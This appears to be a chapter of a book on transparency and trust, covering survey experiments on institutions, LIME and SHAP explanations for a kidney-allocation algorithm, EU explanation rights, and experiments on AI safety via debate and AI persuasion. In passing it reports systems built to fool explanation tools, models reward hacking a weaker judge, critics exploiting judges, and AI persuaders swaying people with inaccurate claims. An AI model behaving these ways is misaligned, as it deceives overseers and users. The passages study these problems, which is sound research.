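Overall, people who learned only what the regulator decided trusted it about as much as those who also knew how or why. Reasons led to more trust than other information only for the schools regulator, whose decision participants considered the hardest. It had fined a school, which could hurt the pupils the regulator was supposed to protect. This fits the Swedish result on road safety, where people also faced an uncomfortable trade-off and responded best to an explanation.

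Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, studied secrecy in international negotiations. In 2015 and 2016, many Europeans protested against planned trade agreements with the United States and Canada, partly because the talks were secret. Juhl and Hilpert asked 2,575 people in Germany to rate an imaginary trade or environmental agreement between the European Union and Australia. Everyone who read about a given agreement got the same description of its likely benefits and drawbacks. Some also read that negotiators had put every proposal online immediately, and others that the public had seen only the results, after the talks ended. The table shows the estimated share who rated the agreement positively.

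| What participants read about the talks | Trade | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| They were open | 56% | 76% |
| They were secret | 36% | 57% |

Secrecy reduced support for both agreements by about 20 percentage points compared with openness, a much larger effect than in the Dutch experiment. Participants in the Swedish experiment did accept a decision made behind closed doors, but they had read the decision-makers' reasons, whereas the Germans in the secret group learned only that the results were online. A government that negotiated in private and then explained itself well might have won back some of the lost support.

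The German participants may also have been right to rate the secret agreement lower. A real trade agreement runs to thousands of pages, and the participants had read only a couple of sentences about this one. If journalists and members of parliament had been able to follow the talks, they might have caught a harmful clause that the description left out. Juhl and Hilpert think people reason roughly this way, although their experiment did not test it.

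### Why acceptance does not show warrant

Participants in the German experiment saw none of the proposals that negotiators had supposedly put online and responded only to a statement that the talks had been open. In *Transparency actually*, de Fine Licht examined such statements directly in an experiment with 1,099 people. Those who thought a decision process was transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But whether they thought it was transparent depended largely on what other sources told them about its openness, and much less on how open it was. She found no direct effect of actual openness on acceptance.

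A committee could therefore gain support by persuading a newspaper to call it open, without becoming more open. De Fine Licht and Naurin also argued, on theoretical grounds, that decision-makers can benefit from merely creating an impression of transparency. A truthful newspaper report would still give readers some evidence if they had reason to trust the newspaper.

People can also trust an institution while knowing little about it. Before the Dutch experiment, about 63 per cent of participants agreed that they trusted the financial regulator to do its job well, but only 28 per cent said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did. Like the surveys after the climate leak, these figures don't show how many people had good grounds for their trust.

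Acceptance is a flawed measure because it rises whether people accept more good decisions or more bad ones. Suppose a town's council makes 100 decisions, half sound and half mistaken. While the council meets in private, residents accept 60 per cent of each kind. It then opens its meetings, and residents find the councillors so polite that they accept 80 per cent of each kind. In an experiment that measured acceptance, this would count as a success, though half of the decisions residents accept are still mistakes.

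In another town, opening the meetings lets residents hear when councillors have ignored an objection. Residents now accept 80 per cent of the sound decisions but only 40 per cent of the mistaken ones. They still accept 60 per cent of decisions overall, so the same experiment would show no effect. But two-thirds of the decisions they accept are now sound, up from half.

The vignette experiments can't distinguish between these towns because the decisions in them are invented, and nobody knows whether they were good. De Fine Licht and Naurin say they are studying perceived legitimacy, meaning whether people believe officials have a right to decide, not whether the institutions deserve that belief. They add that a fall in perceived legitimacy can be good, for example if openness has exposed corruption.

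Tyler's finding has the same limit. People who judge a court by whether it listened to them are using real evidence about its procedure. A judge who listens to both sides will probably miss less, but may still misread a contract. To test whether openness helps people trust the right committees, researchers would need decisions whose quality they already knew, as the fingerprint researchers knew which finger had made each print. Interest rate decisions are hard to use for this because economists still disagree about many of the Fed's choices decades later. Questions with known answers are easier to use, and some researchers use them to test whether reading an AI system's reasoning helps people notice its mistakes.

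## An algorithm that ranks patients for kidneys

Decisions about who gets a kidney can't be checked against a known right answer either. Doctors can find out how long a patient lived with a new kidney, but not whether he should have received it instead of someone who went without. Babic and colleagues use the example of a kidney waiting list to ask what people need to know about an AI system before they trust its decisions. There are not enough kidneys for everyone, so an automated system ranks the patients. It ranks a patient called Tom fairly low, and he demands to know why.

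The system is a black box, meaning nobody can follow how it gets from a patient's record to a position in the queue. Engineers trained it on past cases rather than writing its rules. Training adjusts a vast number of internal values until the results look right, and few of those values mean anything to a doctor.

A hospital could use an interpretable model instead, one simple enough to read directly, such as a formula that predicts diabetes from age, weight and body mass index. Babic and colleagues favour such models where they work but doubt these models can replace systems trained on scans or full medical records. Otherwise the hospital can keep the black box and offer Tom a post hoc explanation of his place in the ranking.

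### What Tom would learn from LIME

One of the best-known methods for producing these explanations is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. The hospital would start with Tom's record and make thousands of slightly altered copies, such as a Tom who is two years older or has spent another year on dialysis. It would run each copy through the system and note the score. LIME then looks for a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few facts, that comes close to those scores. In the notation that Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, take from the original paper, lightly simplified here, it minimises

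Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the system's score for an altered copy z, and g(z) is the simple formula's score for it. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy becomes less like Tom, and Ω(g) is a penalty for making the formula complicated. If the two scores differ by 2 points on a close copy with a weight of 0.9, that copy adds 0.9 × 2² = 3.6 to the total. A distant copy with a weight of 0.1 adds as much only if the scores differ by 6 points, so the formula has to be most accurate near Tom.

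Tom might learn that another year on dialysis would have raised his score by about 3 points. That figure is a straight-line approximation, so it holds only for patients much like him. For example, the system may give no extra credit for time on dialysis beyond eight years.

Babic and Cohen use an imaginary law school to show how far off the line can be. They invented 150 applicants, each with an admissions test score and a college grade average, and fitted a small neural network to separate the good prospects from the rest. It made six mistakes, compared with nine for a simple weighted sum. They drew a straight line that matched the network for applicants with test scores around 165. An applicant who scored 175 and relied on this line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network required at least 3.4.

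The example is a little unfair to LIME, which would draw a new line for the applicant with 175. Babic and Cohen acknowledge this but think it makes matters worse, because the school would then be giving each applicant a different rule. They compare it to a woman who turns a man down, saying she never dates men under six feet, and a month later is dating a man of 5 feet 8 inches. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the woman claimed to have one rule for everybody, whereas LIME only describes how the system behaves near one case. Its descriptions for two applicants can differ and both be accurate.

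SHAP, another popular method, divides the credit for a result among the facts that went into it, as friends might divide a taxi fare. The ride would cost $10 for Alice alone, $15 for Bob alone and $20 for both. If Alice orders the taxi and Bob joins, each adds $10 to the fare. If Bob orders it and Alice joins, he adds $15 and she adds $5. Each pays the average of their two amounts, so Alice pays $7.50 and Bob pays $12.50. SHAP similarly averages how much each fact about Tom, such as his age or years on dialysis, changes the result when the facts are added in different orders.

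Babic and colleagues object that neither method gives Tom a motivating reason, because the system never used the simple formula. He doesn't get a normative reason either. Even an exact account of the system's arithmetic wouldn't tell him why years on dialysis should count for so much, and fitting a line to its scores can't tell him either.

They are right that the formula doesn't justify his place, but calling it a mere rationalisation goes too far. It summarises how the real system responded to thousands of altered versions of Tom's data, so it is rough evidence of what changes the rankings. Its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what produced the output, depends partly on the developer's honesty. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built systems that discriminated by race when scoring real people, but not when scoring the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations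 could then attribute the scores to a harmless feature.

### Giving Tom a justification

Babic and colleagues would rather tell Tom why his place is right, if it is. That would require considering how badly he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how many years of good health it would give him compared with other patients. The hospital might also rule out some considerations, such as race or religion, whatever the consequences. On this account, an automated system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. They argue that people can trust a model that is both reliable and justifiable, even though they can't readily understand it.

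They again model this kind of review on the appeal judge, though they admit that the analogy is imperfect, because an appeal judge reviews reasons someone has already given. The ranking comes without reasons, so somebody at the hospital would have to supply them afterwards. American judges refuse to let government lawyers supply reasons for an agency's decision in this way.

It can also be too easy to find a justification. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue in which 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, come before 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify his place, except perhaps a lottery. But treating the sickest first would produce the same division, and Babic and colleagues treat that rule as a reasonable starting point in another example, about a flu outbreak.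 A lottery is the weaker defence because it would put all the white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws. Someone who saw the whole queue would therefore look for another cause, which they would have no reason to do if they saw only that Tom was 57th.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already made a case for "justifiable AI". In *Explanation and justification*, she imagines putting a loan officer in an MRI scanner while he decides on an application. The scan might show which part of his brain was involved in the refusal, but the applicant wants to know whether the refusal was fair. The bank could justify it by saying that the loan would not have been profitable, but not by citing the applicant's race or saying that the officer had used loan applications as chips in a poker game and lost.

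Hadfield's poker example shows that she asks for more than Babic and colleagues do. The applicant may have been a bad risk, which would give the bank good grounds to defend the refusal, but Hadfield would still call it invalid because of what caused it. She says people need to know the causes of a decision only where a rule forbids some of them. Many decisions meet this condition, because rules against bribery, discrimination and arbitrary choice all forbid certain causes. By this standard, Tom needs some assurance that his ranking did not depend on anything illegitimate.

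Some philosophers go further, arguing that justifiability serves every purpose of transparency at least as well as transparency does. They imagine a second AI system that writes an argument for each decision, although Babic and colleagues are sceptical about automating moral reasoning. In one of the philosophers' examples, a system recommends palliative care for a cancer patient called Dave, partly because of his ethnic group. Reading that chemotherapy would spoil his enjoyment of food, which is central to his life and culture, would help him decide, whereas knowing that the system had used his ethnic group would not. His doctor had overlooked the importance of food to him. Dave could challenge the argument if it were wrong about him. His doctor might also judge better when to trust the system, because an argument for a mistaken recommendation is more likely to contain a false statement or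 a bad inference that she can catch.

Fairness is a harder case for these philosophers. Suppose a bank's system turns down Sam, who is Black, and the stated reason is that his credit score of 680 is below 720. The system turns down similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who reviewed the refusals one at a time would approve every refusal. The philosophers answer that the bank should regularly compare its justifications across cases, which it can do without looking inside the system. That would reveal the unfair treatment of Sam, because each justification includes the threshold. It is less likely to work if the system penalises people for something that isn't in any of the justifications.

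### A penalty for red sports cars

Babic and colleagues describe a simple, open algorithm for allocating organs that would be fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People who understood the algorithm would trust it less, so understanding a system is not enough for trust. The example would test their own claim if the same penalty were hidden inside a black box, where nobody knew about it.

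Suppose Tom is ranked 57th, but would have been 52nd if he didn't own such a car. A doctor asked to justify his place could truthfully say that the five patients who moved ahead of him were slightly sicker or a slightly better match. The patients are so similar that she could have defended the other order just as well. Like the staff who found a voting-rights rationale for the census question, she would be defending a decision that had another cause, though she would not know it.

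The penalty might show up in the results for many patients, but only slowly. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, 60 per cent of whom would normally get a kidney, and 100 of them own red sports cars. If the penalty lowers the owners' chances to 54 per cent, about six owners miss out and six other patients get kidneys instead. Those 12 changed outcomes are too few to noticeably affect the overall success rate of transplants. Even someone who compared owners with everyone else could easily attribute a gap of six percentage points among 100 people to chance. They would need about 530 owners to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard.

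Altering the inputs is much quicker. A tester could take Tom's record, change only the car, and run it again. If his score rose, she would have found the penalty without looking inside the program, but she would first have to think of changing the car. She could get the idea from a list of the information the system receives, and might ask why a hospital was recording what its patients drive. Reading the program would reveal the penalty immediately if an engineer had written it as a rule. In a neural network, it would probably be spread across many internal values, so nobody could simply read it off.

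Babic and colleagues can reply that nobody should trust the system with the hidden penalty, because they require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable, and they treat the sports-car algorithm as an unreliable process in a footnote. But the penalty would hardly change how closely the rate of successful transplants matches the system's predictions, so "reliable" has to mean that the rankings respond to the right facts about patients. The hospital can establish this only by investigating what changes the rankings. Tom needs evidence that someone competent has altered the inputs and looked for penalties like this one, though he doesn't need a complete explanation of how the system works.

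Black kidney patients in the United States have faced a real penalty of this kind. For years, American laboratories commonly estimated kidney function with a formula that raised Black patients' results by about 16 per cent, because studies had found different average blood levels of a waste product in Black participants. Patients could start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their result fell to 20. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9, so he could not start until his kidneys were worse. The national transplant network banned the adjustment in 2022, and the next year told hospitals to correct the waiting times of patients the adjustment had delayed. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 Black patients had been credited with extra waiting time, two years on average.

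Doctors used this formula even though anyone could have read it, so transparency did not prevent the harm. But it made the harm easy to correct, because hospitals could recalculate each patient's old results without the adjustment. If the adjustment had been hidden in an opaque algorithm, someone would first have had to discover it.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Others think that trust in an algorithm should depend mostly on its reliability and that explanations matter little. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out their case before arguing against it. The ethicist Alex John London argues that medicine often lacks a theory of why its treatments work, and that a hospital that chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests. If Tom's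 hospital did the same, more transplants might fail.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a version of this view called computational reliabilism, which adapts Goldman's process reliabilism to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They argue that a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's results if there is good evidence that the simulation is reliable. This evidence can come from checks on the program, comparisons with real data, tests of whether the results hold up under different assumptions, the record of similar simulations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended the idea to medicine, arguing that a doctor can be justified in trusting the chemotherapy dose a reliable system calculates without knowing how the system arrived at it.

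This standard is more demanding than accuracy because it draws on expert knowledge. Buijsman gives the example of a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. The system might do well on a technical test but would still fail Durán's standard, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't indicate criminality. The sports-car penalty would fail for the same reason if the experts knew the system was using information about cars. To apply the standard, they would need to know at least what goes into the system.

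The philosopher Maya Krishnan responds to the worry about discrimination by arguing that a hospital can detect bias from the distribution of outcomes and correct it without an explanation of the algorithm's rankings. This is plausible for race and sex, which hospitals record and know to check, but bias based on the type of car a patient has could go unnoticed because nobody would think to publish results by that category.

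Buijsman's main objection is that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because a person usually makes the final decision. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own. With advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, they were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, mainly because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those helped by a system with 85 per cent accuracy chose worse than those helped by one with 75 per cent accuracy, apparently because they made less effort.

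Explanations are less certain to solve this problem. Buijsman concedes that the usual ones, such as scores for how much each fact mattered, have brought little or no improvement in experiments. He thinks they fail because they don't give people any real understanding of the system. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have done better, but only a few studies have tested them.

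One reason for explaining decisions does not depend on better results. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to informed self-advocacy, which means being able to plan around the rules that govern them and challenge mistakes. Suppose the system ranked Tom using another patient's blood test. A general defence of the hospital's priorities would not help him, but he could correct the error if he learned that the test result had lowered his place. A justification therefore can't fully replace an explanation of what actually affected his ranking.

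Buijsman would keep black boxes out of roles where they in effect make the decision and a person only checks it, but he doesn't conclude that hospitals must avoid them altogether. A system might, for instance, search patients' records for missing tests or signs of a complication, while a committee ranked the patients by criteria it could state. The committee could then explain Tom's place without explaining the system. This would protect Tom from a hidden penalty in the ranking, but would give up any advantage the system had in weighing dozens of facts at once.

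### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

In 2018 a House of Lords committee said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Critics of such demands see a double standard. They argue that if people accept a surgeon's explanation that leaves out her neurons and may miss a prejudice that influenced her, people should accept explanations at the same level from machines. Insisting on more could lead hospitals to choose simpler systems that make worse decisions.

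Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes right, and identified two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. One of their main concerns was automated transport. Ordinary explanations may not be enough there. For example, Buijsman mentions an incident in which Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed the car down on a motorway. People know roughly what mistakes human drivers make because they make the same ones, but that knowledge would not have led anyone to expect this mistake.

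The critics are right that a surgeon's account of her own reasons is weak evidence of what moved her, but that is a reason to check surgeons more carefully, as well as machines. Hospitals have better ways to check machines. To show that irrelevant details influenced judges, researchers had to give different versions of a case to different groups, because a judge can't forget one version before reading the next. A hospital can run Tom's record through the same system a thousand times, changing one fact each time. The system may also rank every patient in a country, so a fault in it would do more harm than one surgeon's prejudice. For both reasons, it is reasonable to demand more testing of the system than of a surgeon, even if nobody demands a fuller explanation.

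### What European law would give Tom

If Tom lived in the European Union, he might have a legal right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" and entitles the people affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Hadfield points out that the law doesn't define what counts as an explanation, and lawyers argued for years about whether it required one.

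The EU's Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

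Because of the words "actually applied", a hospital would probably fall short of this standard if it gave Tom good reasons for his place without saying how the system had used his data. It would also be taking a risk if it gave him LIME's formula without checking that the formula was faithful to the system.

The Court's suggestion about different data resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned €5,000 more". In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that such explanations can give the state more power over people. Parents who learn what would satisfy a child-protection algorithm have little choice but to do it, even if it makes no sense to them, and they still can't question the standard. A counterfactual might help Tom even less, because he can't become ten years younger. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole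 system to the public, including who benefits and who loses.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a second right. A person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system in a decision to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have significantly affected the person, and they must think it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right clearly covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists, including deciding who is eligible for essential public services such as health care. The list doesn't mention transplants, so Tom would have to argue that ranking patients for kidneys counts as deciding who is eligible for such a service.

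The starting date is also arguable. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for Article 86 and most of its duties on high-risk systems. In July 2026 an amending law postponed those duties, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, as National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to keep its original date. But a hospital could argue that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed too, so nobody can use the right until December 2027.

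Neither right would be likely to uncover the sports-car penalty, because the hospital can't tell Tom about a factor it doesn't know the system is using. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argue that the debate about European law has focused too much on isolated individuals with little information or expertise. They want institutions to justify their design and use of a system to someone who can penalise them, especially a well-informed regulator. A regulator could run the entire waiting list through the system twice, once with the data about patients' cars and once without it, and see whose ranking changed.

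## AI systems arguing before people who cannot check them

A regulator can check a ranking by running it again with one fact changed, but rerunning an AI system on a legal or medical question won't show whether its answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second AI system attack the first one's answer in front of a person who couldn't judge it unaided. They wanted a better way to train AI systems, because developers often reward a system for answers that people approve of, which works badly once the answers are too hard for people to assess.

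In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only whether the passport can arrive in time, rather than compare everything about the two places.

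A debate between two AI systems could help a weak judge catch an error in a calculation too long for the judge to check, such as a count of the prime numbers up to about a million (2²⁰). The first system must give the total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong but the halves add up to it, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second system points to it. The first system then has to split that half, and so on. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

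The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only evidence can settle. The claim holds for the primes because the opponent can always narrow down the error until the judge can check it. A misleading argument about economics may not divide into parts the judge can check. Debate researchers worry about "obfuscated" arguments, which are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate.

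Goldman thought that when one speaker fails to answer objections, a novice could treat this as an inconclusive sign that the other knows more. Researchers can test how reliable such signs are by staging debates about questions whose answers they already know.

### Stories the judges could not read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues staged debates between language models, which are AI systems that produce text. The debaters had read a science-fiction story several thousand words long. The judges saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and the debate, which ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked the quotations that matched the text.

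For comparison, a second group of judges questioned a single adviser. The researchers told the adviser to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. A third group had no help. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who have read the story score about 89 per cent on such questions, and the human judges did almost as well. The judges were also good at telling when they were right. In one version of the debate, they were at least 75 per cent sure of their judgments on about two-thirds of the questions, and 94 per cent of those judgments were correct. But the 21 judges were practised, and had been chosen from 30 partly because they explained their decisions well.

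The marked quotations also made the judges' task much easier. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. When people judged wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations. Debate helped here partly by giving the judges evidence they lacked.

### When persuasive debaters help the truth

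Khan and colleagues also made their models more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument, and another model, which didn't know the right answer, picked the most convincing. As the models became more persuasive, judges became more accurate when they heard a debate but less accurate when they heard a single adviser.

A more persuasive adviser can make judges less accurate if it raises their acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and judges accept its answer 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. They are correct in 80 per cent of the first cases and 60 per cent of the second, or 70 per cent overall. If a more persuasive adviser raises the acceptance rates to 90 and 70 per cent, overall accuracy falls to 60 per cent. If judges always accepted the adviser's answer, their accuracy would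 be 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin.

In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so what matters is which side gains more. Khan's team used the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, and gave each model one rating for arguing for right answers and another for wrong ones. If the first rating is higher by d points and the model debates a copy of itself, the chance that the right answer wins is

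1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated side a 64 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 200 gives it 76 per cent. Adding 300 points to both ratings would not change these chances. In these debates, the gap in favour of the correct answer was wider for the more persuasive models, so extra skill did help the correct answer win more often.

The reason the gap widened is less clear. A true answer may have more passages in its favour. But developers had also trained these models to be honest, which may have made them poor at defending falsehoods. Khan and colleagues don't know whether debate would work with deceptive models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points to a related problem. If models argue best for what they believe, a model that holds a false belief may argue for it more convincingly than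 for the truth.

### Debates with nothing hidden

The evidence for debate is weaker when debaters have no text hidden from the judge to quote from. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that in this setting, model judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of debate with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief.

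Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

This is encouraging but less impressive than the results with hidden stories. People who lost confidence in a false belief and then guessed would have scored near 50 per cent, so some of the improvement may come from doubt rather than knowledge. In a second experiment, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4 per cent, which Carro and colleagues could not distinguish from guessing. The five experiments had 507 participants in all, or only about 100 each.

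Combining several people's answers after the debate, with more weight for more confident people, gave a score of 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve the score.

Language models were less dependable judges. They answered most questions correctly even without a debate. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro's team also gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss it in panels of three. Outnumbered copies switched to the majority view more often when they were right (26 per cent) than when they were wrong (18 per cent). Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern, though with three judges the contrast could be due to chance.

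### Critics whose claims the judge checks

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a model acting as judge. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct.

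Adding the critic helped in three of the five model pairings tested. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic therefore made judges better at telling when to rely on the stronger model, not just less willing to rely on it.

In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for example by trying an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but the result makes sense. An objection is useful even from a source the judge has no reason to trust, provided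 the judge can test it; otherwise the judge is again choosing between two experts.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. One independent criticism did about as well as a full debate.

Debate was originally meant for training AI systems, where a weak judge is a bigger problem because the system can learn its weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model trained in mathematics using the approval of a weaker model, which acted as judge. Trained alone, the model soon found ways to win approval for wrong answers, which researchers call reward hacking. When a critic argued against the model, the judge stayed accurate for longer and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. But unless the researchers constrained the model and the critic, the critic could learn to exploit the judge instead.

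### Persuasion without an opponent

Most people who talk to an AI system hear only one side, like the judges with a single adviser. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how persuasive AI systems can be in that position. In the first of its four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

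The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policies and had paid time to research them. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the humans did. In a later experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

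The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been how much they wrote. They produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Across the groups in the first two experiments, the total number of claims a persuader made was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. There were only 13 groups, but the pattern was similar in individual conversations, where accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the persuader had made things up.

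Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on political views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The experiments also can't show whether people moved towards the truth, because most policy disputes have no agreed answer. But participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, so a reader can't rely on her own sense of being well informed.

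### Rhetoric in front of an opponent

A debater may still win by style, even if an opponent points out the false claims and a word limit removes the advantage in quantity. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people AI debates about who was guilty in one of four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as piling on jargon, arguing at greater length, slipping in a logical fallacy, or repeatedly returning to an early impression. That side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

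The tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30 per cent of the participants could identify which side had used the tricks. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of the others).

This is good evidence that style can sway a judge even when the other side can reply. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none of them the other way. They also never let both sides use tricks. In training, both debaters would learn whatever works on the judge, so the tricks might cancel out or might crowd out the evidence. The experiment also didn't test a single adviser, so it doesn't show that debate is worse than relying on one.

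Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But each story had only one speaking order, so the comparison was between two different pairs of stories, and the culprit may have been easier to spot in the first pair.

Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. Those who mentioned it may just have been more careful readers. Still, in all these experiments debate worked best when the judge had something concrete to check, such as a marked quotation or an input that broke a program. Persuasive arguments are most likely to be wrong when the judge has nothing to check and there is no opponent to object.

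### Showing people the system's reasoning

Many AI products now display a model's reasoning as it works towards an answer. Users might hope this text will help them spot mistakes, even though it may not reflect what really produced the answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

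Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula based on all three determined who should be hired. The AI system received only the education and experience ratings. Participants saw the same two ratings for 20 candidates. For another 20, they also saw personality fit, which counted most, and the researchers told them that the AI system lacked it. Participants always made their own decision first, then saw the system's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning with the recommendation, one saw short reasoning and one saw long reasoning. The table shows how often participants' final decisions matched the system's recommendations.

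| Reasoning shown | Participants had the same information | Participants knew more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| Short | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% |

Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the system would be more accurate than people who saw two ratings and less accurate than people who saw three. Agreeing with it more often was therefore sensible for the first 20 candidates, who had two ratings, and unwise for the others, who had three. Seeing the long version raised agreement by 2 percentage points for the first 20 and by more than 4 for the others, so people relied on the system more without getting better at telling when they should.

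Once they had the third rating, participants who saw no reasoning became 18.2 percentage points more accurate, compared with 16.2 points for those who saw the short version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one. Part of this difference may be harmless, because the reasoning had slightly improved people's accuracy on the first 20 candidates, leaving less to gain. But the reasoning could hardly have helped participants tell good recommendations from bad ones, because it discussed education and experience, while the system's mistakes came mostly from information the system didn't have.

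People also use reasons to choose an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. One adviser recommended what the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another made the same recommendation for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite.

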